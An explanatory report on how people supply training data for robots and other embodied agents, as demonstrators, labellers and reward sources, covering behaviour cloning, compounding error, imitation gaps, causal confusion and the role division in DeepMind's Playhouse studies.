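# The Roles of Human Participants in Collecting Data for Robots and Other Embodied AI

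## How robots learn from people, and the three basic roles

An embodied agent is a robot, or a simulated character, that perceives a physical or 3D world and acts in it. Engineers can program an agent by hand when its surroundings are predictable, as on a factory line. Kitchens and warehouses vary too much for that, so developers train agents on data, a large share of which comes from people. People steer robots through tasks, film themselves at work, describe or score recordings, and react to a robot while it practises. A participant is anyone whose actions, judgements or reactions a developer records for training.

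Robotics needs human participants because nobody has a ready-made store of robot experience. OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early large language model, on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of internet text, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world holds around 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that no equivalent public stock of robot data exists. Open X-Embodiment, one of the larger pooled collections, has about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, as Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) report in *RoboReward*. Videos of people doing chores are of limited help because they contain no motor commands, so developers usually have to infer the actions from the images, according to Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) in *Physical AI*. People therefore have to create the missing data, and some companies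 now fill whole halls with people who steer robots all day.

### A mug, a box and some vocabulary

Suppose a robot arm must put a mug in a box. The arm has a gripper and a camera on its wrist, and a second camera stands beside the table. Several times a second, the robot's computer receives an observation, which consists of the two images, the joint positions, and how far the gripper is open. The computer then sends an action, such as a command to move the gripper four millimetres to the left and keep it closed.

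The policy is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into what it does. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) defines it as a mapping from perceived state to desired behaviour. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

An episode is one attempt at the task. The mug episode might end when the mug lands in the box, when thirty seconds have passed, or when a person hits the stop button.

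A reward is the number that reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize over an episode. For the mug, it could be 1 if the mug is in the box at the end and 0 if it isn't. Rewards can be given at every step, but a single reward for the whole episode has become the usual choice in much of robotics, according to Lee and colleagues. Choosing the reward takes some care, because a policy rewarded only for "mug in box" would also get a 1 if the arm dropped the mug in from a height.

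### Copying a person, or maximising a reward

In teleoperation a person, the operator, controls the robot's movements in real time. Say an operator steers the arm through the mug task fifty times. The computer stores every observation together with the action the operator chose, and each stored run is a demonstration. Behaviour cloning then trains the policy, by ordinary supervised learning, to predict the operator's action from the observation. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Gao and colleagues use, it minimises the loss

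$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $o$ is an observation, $a$ is the action the operator took at that observation, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that action. The loss falls as the policy gives more probability to what the operator did. The formula has no term for the mug or the box, so an idle wobble of the operator's hand counts as much as the grasp on which the attempt depends.

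Reinforcement learning works from results. The policy makes its own attempts, each attempt earns rewards, and the algorithm changes the parameters so as to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}$ is the average over episodes that the policy produces, $T$ the number of steps in an episode, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$ (counting from 0), and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the only reward is the final 1 for a mug in the box, $J$ is simply the probability of success.

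The two formulas also average over different data, since behaviour cloning uses the operator's recordings and reinforcement learning uses episodes that the policy itself produces. This difference causes the best-known weakness of behaviour cloning, compounding error. For example, the trained policy might close the gripper a centimetre too far to the left, so that the mug tilts. The operator never tilted a mug, so the demonstrations contain no correct action for this observation. The policy's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and it leads to a situation even less like the demonstrations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the term covariate shift for the underlying mismatch between the demonstrations and what the policy encounters, and lists it among the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies.

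*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic statement of how errors compound. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the observations the expert met, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps when it runs on its own. At each of the $T$ steps, the policy has a chance of about $\epsilon$ of making an error that leads to unfamiliar observations, and it may then err on every remaining step, up to $T$ of them. If a ten-second mug episode has ten actions a second, and the policy errs once in a thousand steps on the operator's observations, it would average 0.1 mistakes per episode if errors didn't affect later steps, but the bound allows as many as ten.

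How bad this gets depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Ross and colleagues also prove a milder bound, $uT\epsilon$, for a policy whose error rate is $\epsilon$ on the observations it reaches by itself. Here $u$ is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes every step after it. An expert can straighten a mug knocked askew in a second or two, so $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the mug is knocked off the table, $u$ is much larger because the expert may not be able to recover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case an algorithm gains nothing from being able to ask the expert what to do in new situations. This is compatible with the milder bound because in that worst case even the expert can't recover from a mistake.

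Robots have a further difficulty, because their actions are continuous quantities such as distances and forces. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the physical system itself damps out disturbances. The result covers every algorithm that learns from expert recordings alone and returns a smooth policy with at most simple random noise. In their simulation of a deliberately hard case, plain behaviour cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, and it improved again when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. The test system was so artificial that sending no commands at all eventually beat every learned policy, and the theorem does not predict how a robot will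 perform on an everyday task such as handling a mug.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning avoids the blow-up in error if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about demonstrations with deliberate exploration added. Participants may therefore teach a robot more with fifty mug placements that start from awkward positions than with fifty immaculate ones.

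Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the policy trains on the situations its own actions lead to. But the arm has to make many attempts, and each one needs a reward. According to Lee and colleagues, the reward usually comes from people who score episodes by hand or from formulas that people tune through long trial and error.

### What the algorithm does with a person's output

Earlier classifications mostly sort teaching by what the person does. Chernova and Thomaz divide it into learning by doing, from observation and from critique. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates demonstrative, corrective and descriptive feedback, among other kinds, and asks whether the person gives it explicitly or implicitly. Those divisions suit someone who is designing an interface. For understanding what a robot ends up learning, it is more useful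 to ask what the learning algorithm does with the person's output:

- If the algorithm copies the output, the person is a source of behaviour. The operator who steers the arm to the mug is one, and so is a person who takes the controls back halfway through a failing attempt.
- If the output is attached to a recording as a description or a judgement, the person is a labeller. "The gripper caught the rim" is a label, and so is a tick for success.
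- If the algorithm trains the policy to make the output itself as large as possible, while the person is still reacting, the person is a reward source.

A person's role depends partly on how the learning algorithm interprets their input. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) reviews several systems in which a human scores a robot's behaviour with a single number. A participant could press the same key in three of these systems, but each algorithm would use the score differently. One learns to predict the score and picks the action with the highest prediction. Another treats the score as a label for whether the action was the best one available. A third treats it as a measure of how much better the action was than the policy's average.

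### One hour, three roles

In the mug example, one participant could fill all three roles within an hour. For the first twenty minutes, she teleoperates the arm through thirty placements, putting the mug back on the table after each. Behaviour cloning uses these demonstrations to train a clumsy first policy. The arm makes forty attempts with this policy, and the participant watches the recordings, pressing one key for success and another for failure. In the last part of the hour, the arm practises live. She presses the same two keys as it moves, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to get more success presses and fewer failure presses. She has been a source of behaviour, then a labeller, then a reward source, although her key presses were the same in the last two roles.

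If she goes home after the labelling and skips the live session, her labels can still become a reward. The developers train a second network, a reward model, on the recordings she marked. It takes in a camera image and outputs the probability that she would call it a success. Training pushes that output towards 1 on images from her successes and towards 0 on images from the failures. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023) describes this as a goal classifier used as the reward function. In RLinf's software guide, *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, the person uses just two keys, "c" to mark the current camera frame as a success and "a" to mark it as a failure. Overnight, the arm practises alone, the reward model scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning maximises the scores.

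By the test, she is still a labeller. The policy maximises a network's prediction of her label, even in situations she never saw. The network might classify a mug held close to the side camera as a mug in the box, whereas a person giving rewards live would see that it wasn't and press the other key. Gao and colleagues warn more generally that accuracy on existing recordings doesn't guarantee reliability once training drives the policy into new states.

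Developers accept the risk because live reactions take so much human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged direct human reward impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead trained a reward model on people's comparisons of short clips, which required human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its simulated world.

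*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a process similar to the mug example, carried out on real robot arms. An operator first teleoperated the arm for about five minutes to gather some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These were used to train a classifier, generally more than 95% accurate, whose output served as the reward. After 20 to 30 demonstrations, the robot began training, during which a person could take over with a 3D mouse. Training took between one and two and a half hours on most tasks, but six hours for fitting a timing belt onto its pulleys.

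Their system is a good check on the three-way test, which it doesn't fit perfectly. The opening five minutes count as labelling, even though a person is steering a robot, because the algorithm uses only the marks of success and failure and never copies the movements. The later demonstrations are harder to classify. The algorithm mixes them with the robot's own experience and favours whatever earns reward, so "copies" is too strong a word. "Source of behaviour" still seems the right name for the person, because the algorithm takes a set of actions from them.

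### Three effects that come with the roles

People also influence the learner in ways the three roles don't cover. Implicit supervision is task information that people convey without intending to teach and that the designers mean to use, such as an operator's glance towards the box just before moving. Reward leakage is information about the reward that reaches the learner through a channel the designers assumed carried none, as when episodes stop early only if the mug has landed in the box. An authority effect is a change in the data, or in what the robot learns, caused by who may instruct whom or whose judgement counts as correct. For example, a supervisor's preference for gripping mugs by the handle may override the habits of five operators.

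Only one of these names, "reward leakage", has an established technical use. Dsouza (2022) applies it to exactly this problem of episode endings in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, and the documentation of imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, includes a warning about the same information leak. For the other two names, the literature has only similar terms. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) sorts human feedback into explicit and implicit, and Gao and colleagues use "control authority" to mean whether the person or the policy is steering at a given moment.

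## People as a source of behaviour

Behaviour cloning needs observations paired with actions, which people can supply using a whole robot, part of one, or none. They can move a robot's arm by hand, steer it remotely, carry only its gripper, or do the task with bare hands while wearing a camera. Recordings made without a robot are easier to collect in bulk, but developers must reconstruct more information before a robot can use them.

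### From the robot's arm to a camera on the head

In hand guiding, which roboticists call kinesthetic teaching, a person holds the robot's arm and moves it through the task while the motors only support its weight. The computer records the positions of the joints and the gripper, but no commands are sent for it to record, and the person's hands appear in the camera images. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, solve both problems by replaying the motion. They put the objects back where they started, run the arm through the recorded positions without anyone holding it, and keep the commands and images from this second run as the demonstration.

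Replay works well while the gripper moves through air. Pressing the pump on a bottle of hand sanitiser is harder, because the recording contains the gripper's position but not the force needed to hold the pump down. The arm's controller behaves like a spring, pushing harder the further the gripper is from its target. Near the target, it pushes too weakly to press the pump all the way down. Li and colleagues had no force sensor, so they measured how far the arm fell short on the first replay and added that error to the commands on a second. This got the pump down but took twice as long and produced jerky actions.

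Teleoperation avoids replay because the operator's commands are already in the form the policy must produce. The usual devices are a VR controller, whose movements the gripper copies, and a spacemouse, a small joystick that sets the gripper's direction and speed. The missing force is a problem for the operator as well as for the recording. A person guiding an arm by hand can feel it touch the table or reach a joint limit, but a VR controller conveys neither. Some laboratories therefore use a leader arm, a twin of the robot that the operator moves by hand while the robot follows. The operator feels the joint limits through the twin, and the computer records the twin's positions as commands.

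With a handheld gripper, a person can demonstrate a task without a robot arm. The person carries a robot gripper with a camera fixed to it and picks up the mug as if with tongs. Software works out the gripper's path from the video. The robot later carries the same camera in the same place, so the policy gets much the same view as in training. Because there is no arm, the recording contains no joint positions, and developers compute them afterwards by inverse kinematics, which finds joint angles that put the gripper at a given point. This can fail, since a person can easily move the gripper along a path that the robot's arm is too short or too slow to follow.

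Egocentric video records a person's activity from a camera worn on their head or body. It shows a human hand and the objects around it, but no part of a robot. To turn the video into demonstrations, developers first estimate the positions of the wrist and fingers in each frame. They then compute a pose for the robot's hand that puts its fingertips in corresponding places, which is called retargeting. Developers can also train a model on the video first and add a smaller set of robot demonstrations later. Neither method recovers force directly, because a firm grip and a light one can look the same on film. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that this weakness was one reason data companies had moved from head-mounted phones to rigs that steer real robot arms.

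### What the method does to the policy

Most comparisons of these methods ask people which one they prefer. Li and colleagues also trained policies on the demonstrations. One person, who had practised equally with hand guiding, a VR controller and a spacemouse, gave 100 demonstrations with each method on each of three tasks: opening a drawer, turning a glass upside down and pressing a sanitiser pump. The person switched methods every ten demonstrations. Each policy then attempted its task 20 times, half of them in situations outside the range of the training data.

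Hand guiding gave the best policies for the drawer, by a wide margin, and for the glass. It did worse on the sanitiser, where the replay trick had made the actions jerky. Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on two measures of the data. Action consistency is high if the demonstrator acts similarly whenever the robot is in a similar position. State diversity is high if the recordings cover many positions. Hand guiding gave more consistent actions on the two tasks without strong contact, while teleoperation generally covered more positions.

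Both properties help, so the team tried mixing the data. Policies trained on a few hand-guided demonstrations and a larger number from VR did 20% better on average than those trained on one method alone. For the glass, the policy trained on 100 mixed demonstrations succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts (75%), compared with 14 (70%) for the one trained on 100 hand-guided demonstrations, so the mixture's main advantage there is that it saves labour. All the training data for the main comparison came from one demonstrator, and somebody else might be better with a VR controller.

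Participants care about the labour involved. In a separate test with 12 students, half of them experienced in training robot policies, people needed less practice with hand guiding and found it less frustrating. They also found it the most physically demanding, and most said they would use teleoperation to collect a large dataset. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares hand guiding with a joystick and hand gestures. Participants again described hand guiding as intuitive. The joystick suited large movements but was awkward for setting the gripper's angle, and gestures felt natural for some final adjustments until the hand tracking failed.

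### Film by the hour

Egocentric video has become an industry because collecting it requires no robot. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reported for CNN that the Californian company Micro1 had about 4,000 people in 71 countries filming themselves cooking, cleaning, gardening and caring for pets. They sent in more than 160,000 hours of video a month, or about 40 hours each, which fits the company's minimum of ten hours a week. Labellerr AI, a data annotation company, films workers in Indian factories.

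Not all of this footage is fit for training. Ravi Rajalingam, the founder of another annotation company, Objectways, told Yang that only about half of what his contractors submit is usable. Micro1 gave no such figure, but if the same is true there, only 80,000 of its 160,000 hours a month would be usable. Micro1's head of robotics data, Arian Sadeghi, thinks that robots will need "probably billions of hours". At 160,000 hours a month, Micro1 would take more than 500 years to collect one billion, although Sadeghi sells the footage and so has an incentive to give a high estimate.

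Filming people attracts interest because it costs less than teleoperation. Yang puts wages for filming at $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region, plus the cost of a phone or a pair of camera glasses. Encord, a San Francisco company whose operators steer robot arms, charges its clients up to $1,000 for an hour of data, according to the Los Angeles Times. Comparing these figures overstates the difference in cost, because the first is a wage and the second is a selling price, but an hour of teleoperation also occupies a robot.

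It is harder to say how much a robot gains from the video. Yang reports that Nvidia, the chip designer, added more than 20,000 hours of first-person video to a robot's training and raised success by more than 50% on tasks such as rolling T-shirts, sorting cards and unscrewing bottle caps. Yang doesn't specify whether the 50% is relative, which could take a robot from 40% success to 60%, or in percentage points, which could take it from 40% to 90%. Either would be a large gain from data with no robot in it. The result doesn't show that video can replace robot demonstrations, since it concerns adding video to the training.

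### Finishing the task and still recording bad data

A person can complete a task every time and still be a poor source of behaviour. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes novices at Siemens who completed tasks on a humanoid robot with jerky movements, long stalls, repeated opening and closing of the gripper, or arms stretched almost to their limits. Behaviour cloning copies all of these flaws. The usual check for success or failure doesn't catch them, so developers find them only when they sort the data.

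Their remedy is a program that reviews each episode as soon as it ends. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, estimates the task's progress at each point, and simpler formulas measure jerk, stalling and the other faults. The operator then gets written advice, such as to grasp an object by its edge so that the other hand has room to take it. On 100 test episodes, the program caught 24 of 28 failures and wrongly flagged two successes as failures. After an episode of about 50 seconds, the review took 43 seconds, or 20 seconds if the program started while the operator was still moving, compared with 15 seconds for a human expert.

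The team tested the advice on three novices, who had to pass an object between the robot's hands. The novice who received the advice succeeded in 87% of 30 episodes, and the two who did not receive it succeeded in 67% and 53%. That gap could easily be due to differences between the people. An episode counted as a success if it had at most three errors, and the program that gave the advice also counted the errors. Nobody trained a policy on the recordings, so the pilot does not show whether the advice made them more useful for training a robot.

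*Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) reports a firmer test, with a much simpler robot skill. Participants saw a two-jointed arm in a series of positions and indicated how it should move from each one to reach a target. A regression then fitted a controller to their answers. Because the researchers had chosen the correct controller in advance, they could compute the best answer for every position and measure how far the learned controller was from the correct one. Over eight rounds of practice, half the participants saw the best answer as an arrow beside their own, and the other half practised without it. Thirty-two people took part in a simulated version and another 32 used a real desktop arm.

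Teaching error fell by 79% on the practised skill, averaged over the two experiments, and by 64% on a second skill that nobody had practised. The 79% comes from the last round of practice, when the arrows were still on the screen. Once the arrows were gone, the simulation group's error was 51% below its starting level. The second skill is better evidence of learning, because participants had no arrows there and the groups without guidance barely improved on it or got worse.

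In *Training People to Reward Robots*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) report that novices learned to teach a skill with only eight "demonstrations". For each one, the computer showed a position and a movement, and the participant rated the movement with a slider, so in this report's terms the participants were labellers. Eight is the minimum because the learning algorithm has eight unknown numbers to estimate.

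Twenty novices took part, ten of them with guidance. After training, robots taught by the guided group followed paths with 89% less error on the practised task, reaching a point. On an unpractised task, reaching a line, the guided group's ratings were 64% closer to the ideal and the robots' path error fell by 70%. Of these two results, only the improvement in ratings is statistically significant. The fall in path error has a p-value of 0.27, so a difference at least this large would occur about 27% of the time if training had no effect on the robots. Sun and colleagues suggest that several policies earn the same reward on the line task, so better ratings need not produce a path closer to the reference.

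The researchers also trained ten more people to supply movements, as in the earlier experiment, and compared the results. For reaching a point, copying the movements gave more accurate paths in runs of up to 2.8 seconds, while learning from ratings worked better in longer runs. This is consistent with compounding error, though a simple reach with a small arm is weak evidence about household chores.

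Practice without special guidance can help too. *How Should We Teach Robots?* found that people whose demonstrations replayed successfully moved smoothly and seemed to have planned the whole task before touching the robot, and that later attempts were usually more direct. However, making demonstrations smoother by discarding failures can remove useful data. Fernando Flores, an operator at Encord who can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour coffee, told the Los Angeles Times that he deletes the record whenever he spills. Keeping the spills would teach a cloned policy to spill, but deleting the whole attempt also removes any moment when he steadied a tilting cup, which is the kind of recovery that a cloned policy lacks. A dataset can keep the recovery and leave out the spill, and some companies deliberately collect recoveries by having operators take over from a struggling robot.

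### Doing a task and showing it

People move differently when they know that somebody is learning from them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Communication in Action* that someone teaching a child to tie shoelaces does it slowly, with large movements, and repeats the awkward part. Parents regularly move this way with infants, which psychologists call "motionese". *Moving higher and higher* cites work by Nagai and Rohlfing in which a simple model of visual attention could use these exaggerations to pick out what to imitate, without prior knowledge of the task.

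Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, turned the difference into a model and tested it. Their demonstrator chooses a path $j$ by considering what an observer would infer from it about the reward function $R$:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}, \qquad P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j) \propto P_{\text{do}}(j \mid R)\,P(R).$$

$P_{\text{do}}(j \mid R)$ is the probability that someone simply pursuing the reward would take the path, $P(R)$ is what the observer believed beforehand, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the demonstrator prefers informative paths. The same reasoning explains why 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2. Both sets are correct, but only the first shows that the lesson is not about the number 2.

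In the first experiment, 60 people moved a marker around a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal, and half for how well a partner did after watching them. Suppose the correct goal is in the top right corner and another possible goal is in the bottom right. Going right and then up takes as many steps as going up and then right, but for most of the way the first route looks like a trip to the wrong corner. People demonstrating for a partner took the clearer route 1.8 times out of three on average, compared with 1.1 for those only doing the task.

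In the second experiment, another 60 people moved over coloured tiles, some safe and some that lost them points. Those doing the task walked straight to the finish, while those showing it detoured over safe colours and went back and forth between them. The showing group revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group. Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which infers the reward a person is pursuing from their behaviour. It recovered the true values of the tiles more accurately from the showing group, even though it assumed that everyone was just doing the task.

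Cloning should respond quite differently to demonstrations meant to teach. An algorithm that infers a reward can treat a detour over safe tiles as evidence that they are safe, while a cloned policy would just learn to make the detour. The arm experiments by Zhu and colleagues offer some support. In the first rounds, people tended to draw big arrows pointing at the target, and most of those without guidance went on to adjust the direction but not the size. A person would understand a big arrow as "over there", but the regression treated its length as the distance to move. No experiment described here settles the question by giving both kinds of algorithm the same recordings of people showing a task and people just doing it.

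The robot's behaviour also changes how people demonstrate. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) had 59 people with no robot experience teach a humanoid eight everyday actions, such as wiping a window or hanging up a phone. People moved the object at 0.24 metres a second when the robot's gaze followed it, compared with 0.32 when the robot stared at a fixed point. When the gaze wandered at random, the speed was in between and not reliably different from either, so people may have been responding more to the robot seeming alive than to it seeming to understand.

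After each demonstration, the robot either copied the whole movement or moved the object straight to its final position. People demonstrated an action 2.6 times on average when the robot copied only the end point, and 1.6 times when it copied the path. An earlier analysis by the same team found that people simplified their second demonstration after a wrong copy and stressed the important parts after a partly correct one. The robot followed a script and learned nothing, so the experiment can't show whether the slower or simpler demonstrations were better to learn from. The results do mean that two robots with the same learning algorithm could receive different data because one of them moves its head.

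### Cues that the policy never gets

An operator may also rely on information that the policy can't observe. Suppose an operator standing beside the table can see whether the mug's handle points left or right, and approaches from that side. If neither of the robot's cameras can see the handle, the recordings will contain identical observations paired with opposite actions. The policy then performs worse because its observations lack information that the demonstrator used, a loss called an imitation gap.

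The loss function makes the problem exact. Let $h$ be the hidden fact, here the side the handle is on. The policy that minimises the behaviour cloning loss is

$$\pi^*(a \mid o) = \sum_h P(h \mid o)\,\pi_{\text{operator}}(a \mid o, h),$$

an average of what the operator does in each case, weighted by how likely the case is given the observation. With handles equally often on either side, the policy goes left half the time and right half the time, and picks the wrong side in half of its attempts. A policy that can output only one average movement would do worse and head straight for the middle. More demonstrations bring the policy closer to this formula, so they don't help. Nor do the recordings contain the sensible thing for a robot in this position to do, which is to move a camera and look, because the operator never had to.

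PointHand is based on the opposite arrangement, in which the operator and the policy get the same cues. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) built this teleoperation interface for a simulated five-fingered hand that had to put a mug in a box. One group of operators saw the hand's real shape. A second group saw only 11 floating coloured points at its fingertips and joints. A third group saw the same 11 points, but only the five on the thumb and index finger were coloured, and the rest were grey. The coloured points also brightened near the mug.

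Eighteen novices, six for each display, practised and then made 100 attempts each. Four experts did the same with the real hand, for a total of 2,200 trials. Novices with the coloured thumb and index finger succeeded in 441 of 600 attempts, against 352 with every point coloured and 320 with the real hand. The first group also reported the lowest mental demand. The groups were small and individual success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points in the real-hand group, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group.

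Yamaguchi and colleagues then trained each policy on 100 successful demonstrations, so that groups with more successes did not supply more training data. One kind of policy received a 3D point cloud from a depth camera and the robot's joint positions. The other received the 11 hand points and two points on the mug. Each figure below is the share of 300 simulated attempts in which the policy put the mug in the box within 400 steps, or 20 seconds.

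| Who collected the data, and what they saw | Successes while collecting | Policy with point cloud | Policy with hand and mug points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, real hand | 320 of 600 | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Novices, all points coloured | 352 of 600 | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Novices, thumb and index finger coloured | 441 of 600 | 46.3% | 57.3% |
| Experts, real hand | 360 of 400 | 62.0% | 70.0% |

The novice group with the most successes produced the worst novice data for one policy and the best for the other. The lead in the last column is only three attempts (57.3% against 56.3%). It was 14 points with a limit of 200 steps and disappeared at 600. The gain from switching policy is more consistent. For the thumb-and-index data, it was positive in all five training repetitions at every time limit.

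The other rows make it difficult to credit this to closing the imitation gap. Data from novices who saw all the points in colour gained nothing, even though these novices saw the same 11 points that their policy received, while data from novices who saw the real hand and never the points gained almost nine percentage points. Yamaguchi and colleagues had wrongly predicted that the thumb-and-index data would be best under both policies. The two policies also differ in network design, and the one with hand points used a simulated, error-free detector to help locate the mug.

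So the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a count of successful demonstrations is a poor guide to their value unless one knows what the policy will observe. Skill mattered more than the display, since the experts' data was the best in both columns even though they had worked with the ordinary view of the hand. A trial on a physical robot is too small to add much. The point-cloud policy succeeded in five to seven of ten attempts with each of the four sets of data.

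### Cues that the policy should ignore

Giving the policy more information can also do harm. The side camera might, for example, see a small lamp on the gripper that comes on just after the gripper starts to close and goes out just after it starts to open. In an episode of 100 steps, the rule "keep the gripper closed if the lamp is on, and open if it is off" matches the operator on 98, missing only the steps when she first closes the gripper and first opens it. Learning to judge from the image when the mug is between the fingers is much harder, and matches the operator on only two more steps.

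A policy that has learned to close the gripper when the lamp is on will do very well on recordings kept aside for testing. On the robot it will never pick up a mug, because the lamp stays off until the gripper closes and the gripper stays open until the lamp comes on. This failure is called causal confusion. The policy has learned to act on something that accompanies the operator's action, here one of its effects, instead of on the operator's reason for it. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because the lamp comes on when the gripper closes in those too.

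Covering the lamp would fix this case, but the mug robot's observation also includes how far the gripper is open, which reveals the same information. Developers can't simply remove that reading, because a policy often needs it to detect whether the robot is already holding the mug. Instead, they can run the policy, notice when the gripper hovers open over the mug, and have a person supply the missing action at that moment.

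## People as labellers of recorded behaviour

Labellers either describe a recording or evaluate it. They describe it by stating what happened, such as "the arm lifted the mug", or by naming the instruction that the recorded behaviour carries out. They evaluate it by marking success or failure, scoring progress, or choosing which recording they prefer.

Descriptions train policies to follow instructions. Behaviour cloning works as before, except that the policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$ receives an instruction $\ell$ along with the observation $o$. "Put the mug in the box" and "put the mug on the shelf" can then produce different actions from the same image.

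Developers mostly use people's evaluations to train success classifiers and reward models. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), which accompanies a collection of 3,718 labelled attempts by real robots, lists other uses. Developers can train a policy to imitate only the good attempts, turn the labels into rewards for reinforcement learning on stored data, or give the policy each attempt's grade as an extra input. The company Physical Intelligence develops this last idea in its RECAP method.

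### Writing the instruction afterwards

Developers can record people doing whatever they like and have someone write a fitting instruction afterwards, called a hindsight instruction, instead of giving people an instruction to follow. *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020) applied this to about seven hours of "play", in which operators moved a robot as they pleased. The researchers cut the play into about ten million overlapping clips of one to two seconds and collected instructions for 10,000 of them. Annotators watched each clip on a loop and wrote what they would tell another person to do to get a similar video.

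A hindsight instruction describes what a robot actually did, so that even a failed attempt can be a useful training example. In *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022), a program writes these instructions for a simulated robot. If the robot reaches for a blue cube by mistake, the program labels the attempt "reach the blue cube". *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (2024) studies the case where a teacher provides the hindsight instruction after the agent tries to follow the original one. Providing this instruction is usually much easier than demonstrating the right behaviour.

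The drawback is that the instruction didn't cause the behaviour. DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) notes that hindsight annotations are "not causally tied to the player's intent". Bayes' rule shows what this does to a cloned policy. If $y$ is a way of moving, a policy trained on hindsight instructions learns

$$P(y \mid \ell) \propto P_{\text{label}}(\ell \mid y)\,P_{\text{play}}(y),$$

where $P_{\text{play}}(y)$ is how often people moved that way when nobody had asked them for anything. Suppose 100 clips of play end with the mug in the box, and the player tossed it in during 60 of them. If annotators write "put the mug in the box" under all 100, the policy will toss the mug 60% of the time. A person who heard the instruction first would rarely do that.

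Giving the instruction first takes more labour than adding it afterwards, because one person has to think of tasks while another carries them out. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) combined the two methods to train SIMA, a DeepMind agent that plays video games. Some participants played freely, and instructions were added to the recordings afterwards. Others worked in pairs, one telling the other what to do. The paired method came from an earlier DeepMind project.

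### Four roles in a simulated house

That project ran from 2020 to 2022 and is still the fullest published example of dividing the human work of training an embodied agent. It took place in a simulated home full of toys and furniture, called the Playroom and later enlarged into the Playhouse. People and agents controlled characters that could walk, move objects and type messages.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) covers the first stage. One participant, the setter, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looked around the room and made up a specific instruction. A second participant, the solver, carried it out. DeepMind collected 610,608 of these episodes, containing 320,144 different setter utterances, and trained agents largely by imitation.

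The team started with imitation instead of human judgements because an untrained agent fails nearly every time, and a judge who can only answer "failure" gives it nothing to learn from. If the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the judge must watch about 1,000 before giving the first useful answer. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) continued with imitation in the larger house and left learning from rewards for later.

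That step came with Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. By then, participants had four roles:

- Setters gave instructions and asked questions, either to a human solver or to the cloned agent.
- Solvers carried out the instructions, and the agent learned to copy them.
- Co-pilots watched the agent work, took control when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed control back.
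- Raters watched recordings afterwards and marked the moments when the solver made progress or went wrong.

Solvers were sources of behaviour and raters were labellers. A setter's instruction works like a descriptive label written in advance. As with a hindsight instruction, the algorithm receives text paired with actions, but the setter's text prompted the actions. The cloning in the 2022 work used only episodes between two people, so co-pilots were not a source of behaviour for it. Their takeovers gave raters recordings of mistakes followed by corrections, and helped the developers find situations in which to test the agent.

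### Turning marks into a reward

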